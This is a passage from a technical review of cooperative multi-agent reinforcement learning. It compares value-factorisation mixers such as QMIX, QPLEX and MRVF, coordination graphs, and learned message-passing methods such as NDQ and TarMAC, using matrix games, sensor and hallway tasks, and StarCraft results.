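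The experiments also changed more than the constraint. Without IGM, the agents' individually best actions need not maximise Q_tot, so the usual shortcut for finding the maximum in the target stops working. The method instead uses the joint action that the team actually took next:

y = r + γ Q_tot(s′, **u**′), where **u**′ comes from the replay buffer

It averages such targets over several steps, as Q(λ) does. Strictly, this kind of target needs a correction when the data come from older policies, but the method omits it. For the StarCraft and football tasks, it also adds a reward bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. A network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed random network, and the bonus is large where the prediction is poor.

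Without the bonus, the unconstrained mixer with the new target reproduced all nine payoffs in each of two matrix games, one with payoffs of 12, −12 and 0 and the other with payoffs of 12, 0 and 10. Its agents chose the pair of actions worth 12 in both games, while QMIX's agents chose pairs worth 0 in the first and 10 in the second. With the bonus, the method learned faster than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three difficult SMAC scenarios, over five runs, and finished ahead of them. It also beat them on three football tasks. When five marines fought six, it learned more slowly than QMIX before catching up, and on MMM2 it had no advantage.

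When *Beyond Monotonicity* removed only the constraint, without adding the new target and the exploration bonus, the result was very poor on scenarios such as 3s5z_vs_3s6z. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' earlier experiments, in which removing the constraint slowed learning. Neither addition consistently helped ordinary QMIX, so the improvement on SMAC came from combining all three changes. Hu and colleagues' tuned QMIX had also done very well on corridor and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, two of the three scenarios where the unconstrained version did best, so some of that version's lead may come from how well each method was tuned.

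### Why teams get stuck, and deciding in several rounds

Most guarantees for these methods assume that the agents already prefer the best joint action, and show that they will keep preferring it. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* analyses what happens from any other starting point. The team's current greedy joint action affects the next fit, for example through the weights in Weighted QMIX or the data that ε-greedy play collects. The new fit may then produce a different greedy joint action, which changes the fit again. A stable point is a joint action that stays greedy after the next fit, so a team that reaches one can stay there. The analysis assumes that each fit reaches its lowest possible error, except for mixers like VDN's, where it follows the gradients.

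On this account, Weighted QMIX fails because the best joint action may not be stable. ResQ, which adds a non-positive correction to a monotonic value, has the best joint action as its only stable point, but the team can drift away from it because other fits are equally good. QPLEX fails because poor joint actions can be stable too.

QPLEX can get stuck in the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0. Suppose both agents currently prefer B and the data cover every joint action equally. QPLEX then cannot value "both A" above "both B", so its best fit shrinks the weights λ_i for "both A" towards zero and gives both joint actions a value of 4, halfway between 8 and 0. It can fit the other seven joint actions exactly. The payoff of 8 should raise the utility of A, but the gradient is multiplied by λ_i, so it vanishes as λ_i goes to zero and the utility stops changing.

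This calculation follows the published formula, but QPLEX's code blocks the gradient through the advantages, so an error on "both A" does raise the utility of A directly. That may be why QPLEX found the best pair in both games of *Beyond Monotonicity*. The analysis probably overstates how prone QPLEX is to this trap in practice, but it can still get stuck, as it did in predator-prey.

The proposed remedy is multi-round value factorisation, or MRVF. In the first round, a monotonic mixer fits the joint values and the agents pick a provisional joint action. In each later round, the mixer fits only the improvement over the previous choice:

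target = max( Q̂(**u**) − Q̂(previous choice), 0 )

In the changed game, "both A" pays 8, "both B" 3 and "both C" 5, and a monotonic fit selects "both C". In the second round the target is 3 for "both A" and 0 for all other joint actions, because none of them pays more than 5. A monotonic mixer can fit that table perfectly. The paper proves that an ideal monotonic fit never settles on a joint action with the lowest target, provided exploration is rare enough and the agents explore together. Each round therefore improves on the last until the team reaches the best joint action. In practice the process runs for at most three rounds and stops early when Q̂ shows no further gain.

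MRVF did very well where coordination failures are heavily penalised. In random games with three agents and five actions, it always found the best outcome, while QMIX got almost the smallest positive reward. With five agents and eight actions, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions give a positive reward, and even MRVF often missed them. In predator-prey, Weighted QMIX performed well with a penalty of 2, but only MRVF still did so with a penalty of 5. MRVF had the best final win rate in six SMAC scenarios, against three for QMIX, but its extra rounds brought only a small gain in SMAC.

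However, the agents no longer act independently, because in every round after the first, each agent's network receives the whole team's provisional actions. The stopping rule also needs Q̂, which takes all the agents' histories and, on most of the SMAC scenarios, the true state. MRVF's SMAC results therefore come from agents with more information than QMIX's. The paper attributes its small gain on SMAC to extra information, since provisional actions reveal what teammates intend and hint at what they can see. MRVF is unlikely to match these results where agents lack a fast communication link.

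### Coordination graphs

A coordination graph also needs a link between agents, but it changes the team value more directly. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, in *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2020), represent the team value as a sum of individual values and pairwise values, one pairwise value for each edge of a graph that connects the agents:

Q_tot(**u**) = Σ_i f_i(u_i) + Σ_(i,j) f_ij(u_i, u_j)

Each sum is averaged over the agents or edges. Connecting every pair of five marines gives 10 edges with 144 action pairs each, so there are 1,440 pairwise values instead of 248,832 joint ones. Neural networks compute the pairwise values from the histories of the two agents in each pair.

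The individually best actions no longer maximise this sum, so the agents have to search for the maximum together at every step. For each action its neighbour could take, an agent sends the neighbour the best total that the sender could achieve. In the 8, −12 and 0 game, agent 2's message to agent 1 is 8 for A and 0 for B or C, so agent 1 plays A at once. The calculation doesn't use the average over agent 2's behaviour, which misleads QMIX in this game. On a graph without loops, one pass of messages in each direction finds the exact maximum. With loops, the agents repeat the exchange several times and the answer is approximate.

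Pairwise values cannot represent some rewards that depend on three agents acting together. Suppose three agents earn a reward for killing an enemy if they all attack, but the team loses P if only one or two attack and gets 0 if none do. In a sum of individual and pairwise values, the value of three attackers must equal three times the value of two, minus three times the value of one, plus the value of none. That is −3P + 3P + 0, so if the graph fits the other cases exactly, it gives the triple attack a value of 0, however large the true reward.

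Böhmer and colleagues designed the predator-prey task with penalties to test this kind of coordination, and agents using their coordination graphs learned to hunt where agents trained with VDN and QMIX did not. The number of edges and messages grows with the square of the team size. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2022) therefore chooses the edges at each step, keeping those where an agent's value depends most on its partner's action. This reduces the number of messages, but the agents still have to exchange some before every action.

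### Which tasks reward a richer mixer

The case against monotonicity is strongest when the team is heavily penalised for one agent acting alone at the wrong moment. Matrix games and predator-prey with penalties have this structure, and QMIX fails in both, even with plenty of data or a larger mixer. Among methods without communication, Weighted QMIX has the best record on moderate penalties, though its guarantee does not cover partial observability. Baisero and colleagues did not test Q+FIX on tasks like these. QPLEX, which in theory can represent much the same functions, failed one of them, so a builder should test Q+FIX across a range of penalties before relying on it for such tasks.

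StarCraft is closer to the opposite case. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* analyses a fight of three Stalkers against five Zealots, where the maximum return is 1,000 points. Damage accounts for 750 of them, and one unit's action in one step changes only the damage that unit deals. Monotonic mixers can often handle even the choice of target, which is strictly non-monotonic because each marine does better by shooting what its teammate shoots. If one enemy is slightly weaker, shooting it has the highest payoff averaged over the teammate's choices, and a monotonic mixer can settle on the right pair of actions.

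On such tasks the constraint does little harm and seems to help. It removes the upside-down solutions and keeps the maximum in the target correct and easy to compute. Hu and colleagues' tuned QMIX led their comparison on SMAC, and *Beyond Monotonicity* found that removing the constraint without other changes made QMIX much worse. The Q+FIX results on SMACv2 suggest that a richer mixer can still help on randomised fights, but the margins are modest and come from five runs per scenario. For a StarCraft-like task, tuning QMIX and VDN properly is a better first step than trying a new mixer, and Q+FIX-sum is an easy second step.

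None of these mixers or losses gives an agent information it has not observed, because each agent's utilities still depend only on its own history. MRVF and coordination graphs can pass on some of what a teammate knows, but only because they let the agents communicate.

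## Recognising errors caused by missing information

Suppose marine 1 has the same history τ_1 in two different states, but should attack in one and retreat in the other. It takes the action with the highest Q_1(τ_1, u_1), so it acts the same way in both states whatever mixer is used. A mixer that takes the true state as input can distinguish the two, but training can only push the same utilities up in one state and down in the other. Choosing actions at random would not let the marine match its action to the state either, because the probabilities would be the same in both.

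The best the marine can do is take the action with the highest average value over the states consistent with its history. In the earlier example of going left, going right or holding, that action is holding, which earns 5, whereas a marine that knew the state would earn 10.

Missing information often doesn't reduce a team's return. The same action may be best whatever the missing fact is, a teammate who knows the fact may be able to do the job instead, or the team may have a fixed plan that works in every case. Measuring the loss from not communicating therefore requires comparing two values for the whole team. The no-message optimum is the best return any team can reach when agents act only on their own histories. The full-communication optimum is the best return when all agents share everything they observe, with no penalty for communicating.

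In *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed two small tasks on which QMIX did worse than NDQ, their method for adding short learned messages to value factorisation. They attributed both results to what the agents could not know about each other or the state, but the rules of the tasks support this explanation in only one case.

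### The sensor task: one missing bit

Three sensors stand in a row. Sensors 1 and 2 can scan area 1, and sensors 2 and 3 can scan area 2. Each scan reduces the team's reward by 5, and the team locates a target only if two sensors scan its area at the same step. Target 1 is always in area 1, and locating it earns a reward of 20. Target 2 appears in area 2 with probability 0.5 at each step, and locating it earns 30. Sensors see only nearby areas, so sensor 1 does not know whether target 2 is there.

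Sensor 2 has to choose between the areas. If target 2 is present, sensors 2 and 3 should scan area 2 while sensor 1 stays off, which earns 30 − 10 = 20. If target 2 is absent, sensors 1 and 2 should scan area 1, which earns 20 − 10 = 10. A team that shares what it sees therefore averages 15 per step.

Without messages, sensor 1 has to behave the same way in both cases:

| Sensor 1 | Target 2 present | Target 2 absent | Average per step |
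|---|---|---|---|
| Always scans area 1 | 30 − 15 = 15 | 20 − 10 = 10 | 12.5 |
| Never scans | 30 − 10 = 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Knows about target 2 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

In each row, sensors 2 and 3 respond as well as they can. If sensor 1 scans with probability p, the team earns at most the larger of 7.5 + 5p and 10 − 5p, which never exceeds 12.5. Remembering earlier steps doesn't help, because target 2 appears with probability 1/2 at each step, independently of the past. The optimum without messages is therefore 12.5.

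QMIX earned 12.5. Wang and colleagues call its policy sub-optimal, which is true compared with a team that can communicate, but no team without communication can earn more, so a different mixer would not have helped. The missing bit is worth 2.5 per step because, without it, sensor 1 wastes a scan on half the steps. NDQ learned to have sensor 3 send sensor 1 that bit, and its team then performed optimally.

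The training loss would not reveal a fault like this. A mixer that receives the true state can predict exactly what the silent team earns with or without target 2, so the error on the team's own play can shrink to zero while the team keeps losing 2.5 per step.

### The hallway task: nothing missing

In the hallway task, two agents start at random positions in separate corridors, each one to four steps from a shared goal, g. Each agent sees its own position but not its teammate's, and can move left, move right or stay still. The team earns 10 if both reach g on the same step. If one arrives first, the game ends with no reward. A game lasts at most 14 steps.

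QMIX lost about half of its games, and Wang and colleagues present the task as an example of how severe miscoordination can become over many steps when agents do not communicate. NDQ won every game. In one of its episodes, agent A started four steps from g and agent B three. B walked to the last position before g, signalled, and waited until A signalled that it had reached the same point in its own corridor. They then entered g together.

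A team can win every game without messages if each agent plans to arrive at step 4. An agent that starts k steps from g waits 4 − k steps and then walks. In the episode above, B would wait one step and both would arrive at step 4, the earliest A could get there. The plan needs only the agent's own position and a count of the steps so far, both of which are in its history. The no-message optimum is therefore a win in every game. Sharing positions would let agents who start close to g finish sooner, but with γ = 0.99 this raises the expected discounted return only from 9.70 to 9.79.

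So QMIX's result on this task is a failure of learning. The monotonic constraint does not rule the plan out, since each agent can give a utility of 1 to the plan's next action and 0 to the others, but it may have made the plan harder to find. When both agents are one step from g, stepping in earns a reward of 10 if the teammate also steps in and nothing if the teammate waits, which is the non-monotonic pattern behind relative overgeneralisation. The agents also have to settle on one of 11 equally reliable arrival times, from step 4 to step 14. If both walked straight to g, they would win only when they started at equal distances, which happens in one game in four. QMIX won about half its games, so its agents had learned some of the waiting but not all.

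Later papers applied the original interpretation to larger versions of the hallway task. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) reports that QMIX failed on hallways with more agents, while a baseline that sent every agent a message from every teammate at each step succeeded. It concludes that the task requires frequent communication. *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) goes further, stating that fully decomposed methods cannot solve the hallway when starting positions are random. Its version has 12 agents in several groups. The members of a group must arrive together, and if two groups try to enter at the same step, they stay where they are and receive a penalty.

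The silent plan also works in this version. The first group arrives at the step equal to the length of the longest corridor, the next group one step later, and so on. The time limit is ten steps more than the length of the longest corridor, so up to 11 groups can arrive in time. Coordination graphs won on this task, but they add both messages and a richer team value, so the result does not show which of the two made the difference.

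More recent evidence fits the silent plan. In *MUTE*, Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained a team that communicated without limits, then trained it to stop sending messages that added little to the team value. The team still won 100% of hallway games after cutting 99% of its messages, and 100% of games in a grouped version after cutting 90%. QMIX and MAPPO, a policy-gradient method, did not reach 100% on either when trained without messages. Messages evidently made the solution easier to find, although the agents needed hardly any to carry it out.

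A low score can have three causes. In a mixer error, a good silent policy exists, but the factorised team value leads the agents to choose a worse one, as in the game with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0. In an information error, no silent policy does better than the one the team has learned. In a learning error, a better silent policy exists and the mixer can represent it, but training has not found it.

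### A lower bound on what silence costs

For the sensors, a few lines of arithmetic gave the cost of silence. Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, offer a general lower bound. Let u_i* be agent i's part of the best joint action in the true state, and let I_i be the mutual information between the state and u_i*, given what agent i observes. I_i measures how much of the agent's uncertainty about its best action would disappear if it saw the state. If agent i has |U_i| actions, the bound is

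V_comm − V_silent ≥ Δ/(1 − γ) · Σ_i max(I_i − log 2, 0) / log |U_i|

Here Δ is the least reward that the team loses at a step for each agent that acts wrongly. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to convert the missing information into a minimum probability that agent i picks the wrong action. Multiplying these probabilities by Δ gives a minimum loss per step, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the losses over time.

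Suppose an agent has five actions, each equally likely to be the best, and sees nothing that helps it choose. Then I_i = log 5, and the bound implies that the agent errs at least 57% of the time, while its actual error rate is 80%.

The bound is zero for the sensors because sensor 1 lacks exactly one bit, so I_1 = log 2 and the numerator vanishes. Silence actually loses 2.5 per step. The bound is also zero whenever an agent is unsure which of just two actions is best. The log 2 appears because the proof replaces one entropy term with its largest possible value. Keeping the exact term, and counting only the two actions that are ever best for sensor 1, gives an error rate of at least one half. Since Δ is 10/3 in this task, the loss is then at least 1.67 per step, which is closer to the actual 2.5. Amoh and colleagues print a separate formula for two-action choices, but it cannot be right, because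 it implies that an agent with no missing information still errs at least half the time.

The bound also applies only if the best joint action is a fixed function of the state and each agent's mistake adds its own loss. This holds in the paper's hospital simulation, where every doctor who treats a patient without seeing the relevant risk adds a separate penalty. It fails in the hallway, where most steps give no reward whatever the agents do, so Δ is zero. The missing information I_i is still positive there, because an agent's quickest safe move depends on where its teammate is, yet a team can win every game without communicating. A positive I_i therefore does not prove that communication is necessary, although Amoh and colleagues describe their theorem as showing that it does.

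The last step of the proof also seems to require that a wrong action never leads to a better future than the right one, which the theorem does not assume. Suppose the right action gives a reward of 10 now and nothing afterwards, while a wrong one gives nothing now and 9 at the next step. Ignoring discounting, the mistake reduces the total reward by 1, but the proof uses a loss of 10. Finally, I_i depends on the agent's current observation. For agents with memory, it should depend on the history τ_i instead, and the missing information may then be much smaller.

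The bound is best read as an explanation of what makes a lack of communication harmful: many plausible best actions, little local evidence about which is right, and a large loss of reward from each mistake. It is too loose to use as a test on a real task.

### When a message is worth its price

Most teams communicate some of the time. Goldman and Zilberstein model this by adding messages to the Dec-POMDP, each with a penalty except for a null message. Each agent has one policy for choosing actions and another for choosing messages. At each step, it acts, observes and may send a message. In their planning method, when either agent starts an exchange, both learn the full state and the team incurs a single penalty.

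In the sensor task, sensor 3 only needs to send a message when target 2 appears, because sensor 1 can take silence to mean that the target is absent. Each message saves a scan that carries a penalty of 5, so the team should send it only if its own penalty is less than 5.

Goldman and Zilberstein study when agents should communicate. Between exchanges, each agent follows its own behaviour until the next exchange, and the planner searches for the behaviours and exchange times that give the highest reward after communication costs. Their main results cover the same restricted class of tasks as their NP-completeness result, in which the agents do not interfere with each other. They had proved earlier that the latest observations of such agents are enough to recover the full state, so no agent has to send its whole history. The hallway comes close to this case until an agent reaches g, and one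 exchange of positions at the start would let each agent predict the other's walk. The sensors would need a new exchange at every step, because the information about target 2 is out of date one step later.

When each agent heads for a local goal between exchanges, the computation needed for planning grows only polynomially with the number of states. However, planning the agents' behaviours separately does not guarantee the best team policy. The method also plans from a known model of the task, which QMIX's learners do not have, so a builder can borrow its reasoning about trade-offs more easily than its algorithms.

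### Passing information through actions

Agents without a message channel can still inform each other. A marine sees the last actions of the teammates in its view, and those actions may depend on things that only the teammates have seen. The no-message optimum includes everything a team can gain from this implicit communication.

Signalling through actions gains nothing in the original sensor task, because target 2 may vanish before sensor 1 can react. It would help if target 2 stayed present or absent for two steps at a time and sensor 1 could see which area sensor 2 had just scanned. On the first step of each pair, sensor 1 would scan as before and the team would average 12.5. On the second, sensor 1 would know whether target 2 was present, and the average would be 15. The best average without messages would therefore rise to 13.75. Sensor 2 would lose no reward by signalling, because it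 would be making the scan it should make anyway.

Signals that reduce the team's reward are harder to learn. For example, a speaker sees a coin land, and a listener earns the team 10 points by naming the side correctly. Before the listener answers, the speaker visibly takes either action A, which doesn't change the score, or action B, which subtracts 1 point. If the speaker plays B for heads and A for tails, and the listener knows this code, the team averages 9.5 points, compared with 5 from guessing.

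Suppose the listener follows the code with probability p and guesses otherwise. When the coin shows heads, B earns 4 + 5p on average and A earns 5 − 5p, so B is better only if the listener already follows the code with p above 0.1. If the listener ignores the speaker's actions, the speaker learns that B just loses a point. Once the speaker always plays A, its actions no longer depend on the coin, and the listener can learn nothing from them. The pair is then stuck at an average reward of 5, much as agents in the penalty games get stuck on a safe joint action.

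Random exploration makes this worse. If the speaker acts at random with probability ε, and half of its random actions give the wrong signal, a listener who follows the code is right with probability 1 − ε/2. This is 97.5% at ε = 0.05 but only 50% at ε = 1, where QMIX's training on SMAC begins. The signal is therefore least reliable early in training, before the listener has learned that it carries information.

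*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) removed the noise that exploration adds to teammates' actions in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Centralised training lets each agent receive both the action its teammate took and the greedy action, which the teammate would have taken without exploring. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the two actions are always the same and no extra channel is needed. The agents learned to inform each other through play even though they used a simple mixer, a summed team value like VDN's. They achieved the best results of any learning method at the time for teams of two to five players who had trained together.

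*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports that agents that adapt to each other can learn brittle conventions, which then fail with partners that do not adapt. The hallway plan is such a convention, since an agent that arrives at step 4 loses every game with a partner that arrives at step 5. The paper attributes the problem to task design, because the same models learned policies grounded in their observations when a task required it. If members will be swapped between teams, the no-message optimum of a jointly trained team is too optimistic a target.

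### Training the team three times

Real tasks are usually too large for the arithmetic that settled the sensor and hallway cases. A builder can still narrow down the fault by training the same team in three ways:

- The local team acts on its own observations, as it will in use.
- In the sharing team, every agent also receives all its teammates' observations and last actions at every step. The agent networks, mixer and settings otherwise stay the same.
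- A central controller receives all of this too, but chooses the whole joint action itself. In larger teams it can do so one agent at a time.

A team whose agents share all their observations has the same optimum as a central controller, because agents who know the same things can each work out the best joint action and carry out their own part. If the central controller scores clearly higher, the cause is the factorisation or its training, not missing information.

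A gap between the local team and the sharing team is harder to read. It shows that the teammates' observations helped, but they may have supplied a fact that the agents needed or may only have made a good policy easier to find. Applied to the tasks with known answers, the comparison looks like this:

| Task | Local team (QMIX) | Sharing team | Central controller | No-message optimum | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
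| Matrix game with payoffs 8, −12 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Mixer |
| Sensors | 12.5 | 15 | 15 | 12.5 | Information |
| Hallway, two agents | about half of games won | all won | all won | all won | Learning |

The local scores are QMIX's measured results. The other entries follow from the rules, and NDQ's results with messages support the sharing team's entries in the last two rows. The agents in the matrix game have nothing to share, so sharing doesn't change QMIX's score. The three trained teams show the same pattern on the sensor and hallway tasks, and only the no-message optimum distinguishes the two tasks.

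In a large task, the best score a team can reach without communicating is unknown, but the score of any silent policy is a lower bound on it. If a hand-written silent policy beats the team trained on local observations, this proves that at least part of the gap between that team and the one that shares information is a learning error. The same is true if the local team improves with a longer exploration schedule, a step counter among its inputs, or training to imitate the sharing team. If several serious attempts fail to raise the local team's score, missing information becomes the more likely explanation, though only a calculation can prove it. The quickest way to get one is often to solve a smaller version of the task exactly, with two agents and a few steps.

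It also helps to repeat the comparison with different mixers. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* did this on a StarCraft map where one flying scout watches the enemy and the other units must search for it unless the scout sends them messages. Adding the same message system to VDN, QMIX and QPLEX greatly improved all three. Since the gain appeared with every mixer and the scout had information the others lacked, the poor performance without messages seems to come from missing information.

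Testing whether a team needs messages requires training one without them. Wang and colleagues removed all messages from trained NDQ teams in StarCraft fights where each unit's sight range was 2 instead of 9, and win rates fell dramatically. This shows that those teams relied on their messages, but not how well a team trained without messages would do. The NDQ agents in the hallway waited for a signal before stepping in, so cutting the signal would make them fail even though they could have learned to do without it.

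The sharing team should receive only what the agents observe. The true state would include enemies that no marine can see, and no message could close the resulting gap. Sharing also makes the inputs much larger, which can slow learning enough to hide the value of the information. In a foraging task where agents must collect food together, *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* found that QMIX did well without messages while the baseline with full communication struggled. Extra information cannot lower the best achievable return, so a sharing team that scores below the local one has a learning problem and needs more training or better settings before the two can be usefully compared. If all three teams score poorly, the builder should look first at exploration, the reward and the training settings.

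## Adding messages between agents

If the comparison of trained teams points to missing information, as it does for the sensors, the agents need a way to share what they see. A message channel changes value factorisation in one place. Agent i's utility becomes

Q_i(τ_i, m_i, u_i)

where m_i contains the messages that agent i has received by the time it acts. A marine with the same history in two states can now have different utilities after different messages, so it can learn to attack after one and retreat after the other. The mixer stays the same, and IGM holds given the messages:

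argmax_**u** Q_tot(**τ**, **m**, **u**) = ( argmax_{u_1} Q_1(τ_1, m_1, u_1), …, argmax_{u_n} Q_n(τ_n, m_n, u_n) )

The proof for monotonic mixers changes one agent's action at a time while the other agents' utilities stay fixed. It still holds if every agent sends its message before choosing an action. But if marine 1 told marine 2 which action it had just chosen, changing that action would also change marine 2's utilities. Marine 1 ranks its actions by its own utility, so it would ignore this effect, and the agents' separate choices might no longer maximise Q_tot. IGM covers only the actions, so a team can satisfy it while sending useless messages.

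QMIX's squared error can train the sender as well as the receiver. If agent i sends m_ij to agent j, and θ_c are the parameters of the network that writes messages, the gradient for θ_c is proportional to

(Q_tot − y) · ∂Q_tot/∂Q_j · ∂Q_j/∂m_ij · ∂m_ij/∂θ_c

If agent j ignores the message, its utilities do not depend on it and the third factor is zero, so the sender cannot learn to write better messages. Similarly, the speaker in the coin example had no reason to send the signal when the listener ignored it.

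### What to send, to whom, when and at what cost

An agent can send its raw observation, the hidden state of its recurrent network, its intended action, or a short list of numbers produced by a separate trained network. These messages describe what the agent has seen or plans to do, whereas messages in coordination graphs hold partial totals used to find the best joint action.

The number of messages depends on who receives them. Five marines form 20 ordered pairs, so sending a separate three-number message for each pair takes 60 numbers per step, while broadcasting one three-number message per marine takes 15. For 27 marines, the totals are 2,106 and 81.

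Some methods deliver a message in time for the receiver to use it in the same step, and others deliver it one step later. The delay does little harm if the message gives the position of a prey that stands still. In the sensor task it would make the message worthless, because target 2 appears at random at every step.

Designers can limit communication by subtracting from the team's reward for each message, penalising informative messages during training, or capping how much agents send. Without any of these, agents that share one reward have little reason to withhold messages. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) tested IC3Net, which has a learned gate that can block an agent's messages, and found that the gate effectively stays open in fully cooperative tasks.

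They also propose comparing caps across methods by each agent's traffic per step, σ · k · d, where the agent sends d numbers to a fraction σ of the team in each of k rounds. The traffic is 8 whether an agent broadcasts eight numbers once, sends 16 numbers once to half the team, or broadcasts four numbers in each of two rounds.

### From RIAL to TarMAC

Foerster, Assael and colleagues introduced two of the first deep-learning methods for communication in 2016. In RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), a message is a second discrete action that each agent picks by Q-learning, so the sender learns whether a message was useful only from the reward. In DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), agents send real numbers during training, and the receiver's error flows back through the channel to the sender, as in the gradient above. DIAL also adds noise to these numbers, which pushes them towards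 extremes so that the agents can round them to discrete messages after training.

CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus published in the same year, gives each agent the average of its teammates' hidden states. The average takes little computation but does not show which teammate reported what, so reports from two scouts can get mixed together.

TarMAC (Das et al., 2019) replaces the plain average with attention. Each sender attaches a key to its message, a list of numbers that describes whom the message is for. Each receiver compares the keys with its own query and gives more weight to the messages that match. Das and colleagues designed TarMAC for policy-gradient learning, so the QMIX+TarMAC baseline in later papers is an adaptation.

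### NDQ's message encoder

Wang and colleagues built NDQ on top of QMIX. An encoder network takes the sender's history τ_i and the receiver's identity j and outputs the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 in every entry. The message m_ij is a random draw from this Gaussian. Wang's team calls each entry of the message a bit, although it is a real number.

The noise forces the encoder to separate messages with different content. A receiver that sets its threshold halfway between the means of two messages misreads about 0.6% of them when the means are 0 and 5, but 31% when they are 0 and 1.

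Besides the usual squared error, two further terms shape the messages. For each receiver j, the encoder should maximise

I(A_j ; M_ij | T_j, M_(−i)j) − β H(M_ij)

Here A_j is agent j's action, T_j its history, and M_(−i)j the messages from everyone except agent i. The first term is the information that agent i's message gives about agent j's action beyond what agent j already has. The second is the message's entropy, which measures how much the message varies, and β sets how heavily it is penalised. The encoder should therefore send messages that affect the receiver's action and otherwise send as little as possible.

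Computing either term exactly is infeasible, so Wang and colleagues train on bounds. For the first term, an extra network q predicts agent j's action from its history and incoming messages. The information m_ij gives about the action equals the uncertainty about the action without m_ij minus the uncertainty with it. The cross-entropy error of q is never smaller than the second uncertainty, so subtracting this error from the first uncertainty gives a lower bound on the information.

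They then drop the first uncertainty because it is never negative. The remaining term, a negated cross-entropy, is never above zero, and the information is never below zero, so the final inequality holds trivially. The loss can still work, because the dropped term does not depend on what agent i sends to agent j, and reducing the error of q still raises the earlier, tighter bound.

Because the message's variance is constant, the entropy in the second term differs only by a constant from the information the message carries about the sender's history. That information is at most the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the message's distribution and any fixed reference distribution. With a standard Gaussian as the reference, the divergence is half the squared mean for each entry. The penalty is then β/2 times the sum of the squared means,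 so an entry with a mean of 0 adds nothing and one with a mean of 5 adds 12.5β.

### Cutting messages entry by entry

Under this penalty, entries that do not help the receiver end up with means near zero. The noise in each entry is independent, so the sender can decide on each one separately. It drops entries whose means fall below a threshold (2 in the sensor task, 3 in the hallway) and sends a short mask marking the gaps, which the receiver fills with zeros. If it drops every entry, it sends nothing. The threshold therefore determines what the agent sends, to whom and when.

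In the sensor task, β determined which sensors sent messages. At β = 0.001, only sensor 3 sent messages, and only to sensor 1, which is all the task needs. At 0.00001, sensors 2 and 3 both sent messages to sensor 1, one of them redundant. At 1, the penalty stopped all the sensors from sending messages. In a control task where two agents searched separate rooms, NDQ scored 96 with or without its messages, and QMIX also scored 96.

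### NDQ in StarCraft

Wang and colleagues then tested NDQ on six StarCraft maps with each unit's sight cut from 9 to 2. They trained every method for 20 million steps with five random seeds, and paused every 100,000 steps for 48 test fights against the game's AI at medium difficulty. Messages had three entries.

| Map | The fight | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| 3b_vs_1h1m | 3 Banelings against a Hydralisk and the Medivac that heals it | All three must strike at once, or the Hydralisk recovers |
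| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | The Stalkers must alternate between shooting and fleeing |
| 5z_vs_1ul | 5 Zealots against an Ultralisk | Positions and timing must be right |
| MMM | Two identical squads of 10 | The Medivac must find out who is hurt |
| 1o2r_vs_4r | An Overseer and 2 Roaches against 4 Reapers | Only the Overseer knows where the enemy is |
| 1o10b_vs_1r | An Overseer and 10 Banelings against a Roach | Only the Overseer knows where the enemy is |

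The two Overseer maps are the clearest cases of missing information. In 1o2r_vs_4r, the Overseer, a flying scout without weapons, starts next to the four Reapers at a random point. The two Roaches start at a different random point and must find and kill the Reapers. Until a Roach comes close, its observations don't depend on where the Reapers are, so without a message it can only search. In 1o10b_vs_1r, the terrain is full of cliffs and the Banelings are scattered at random. The Banelings have nothing to report, and the Overseer only needs to send its position.

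NDQ outperformed QMIX, most clearly on the two Overseer maps and on 3b_vs_1h1m. It also beat QMIX+TarMAC by a wide margin, and TarMAC without QMIX's mixer struggled on all six maps. Cutting 80% of NDQ's messages at test time made little difference, but cutting the 80% of QMIX+TarMAC's messages with the lowest attention weights lowered its win rates significantly. Removing all of NDQ's messages made its win rates collapse, so the remaining 20% mattered.

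The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds. On 1o10b_vs_1r, 11 agents form 110 ordered pairs, and the Overseer, which acts as the scout, is the sender in only ten of them. A team could therefore cut 90% of its messages and keep all of the Overseer's. The StarCraft runs also used β = 0.00001, the value that left a redundant message in the sensor task. They may have kept redundant messages too, but rewards differ so much between the two tasks that the comparison is only weak evidence.

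The QMIX baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. It used PyMARL's default settings with 16 parallel games, and Hu, Harding and colleagues later traced QMIX's poor results on parallel games to the optimiser. Better settings might narrow the gap on maps such as 3s_vs_5z and MMM, but they could not give the Roaches the Reapers' location.

### Other goals for a message

NDQ trains a message to inform the receiver's action. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) uses a different goal, predicting each agent's next observation. Its method, MARC, adds attention-based messages of ten numbers to VDN or QMIX. A recurrent network makes the prediction from the agent's earlier observations and messages, and MARC adds the prediction error to the loss.

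They justify this with a theorem that uncertainty about the next observation is no greater with the earlier messages than without them. But extra information never increases uncertainty on average, so the theorem would hold even if the messages were pure noise. Also, a message that helps predict the next observation may contain nothing a teammate needs for its decision.

The extra loss did change the messages. In one winning fight of two Colossi against 64 Zerglings, the message values stayed between about −4 and 4 with the loss, and between about −10 and 10 without it. Pina and colleagues take the narrower range as a sign of more precise messages, but it could equally mean that the messages carry less information.

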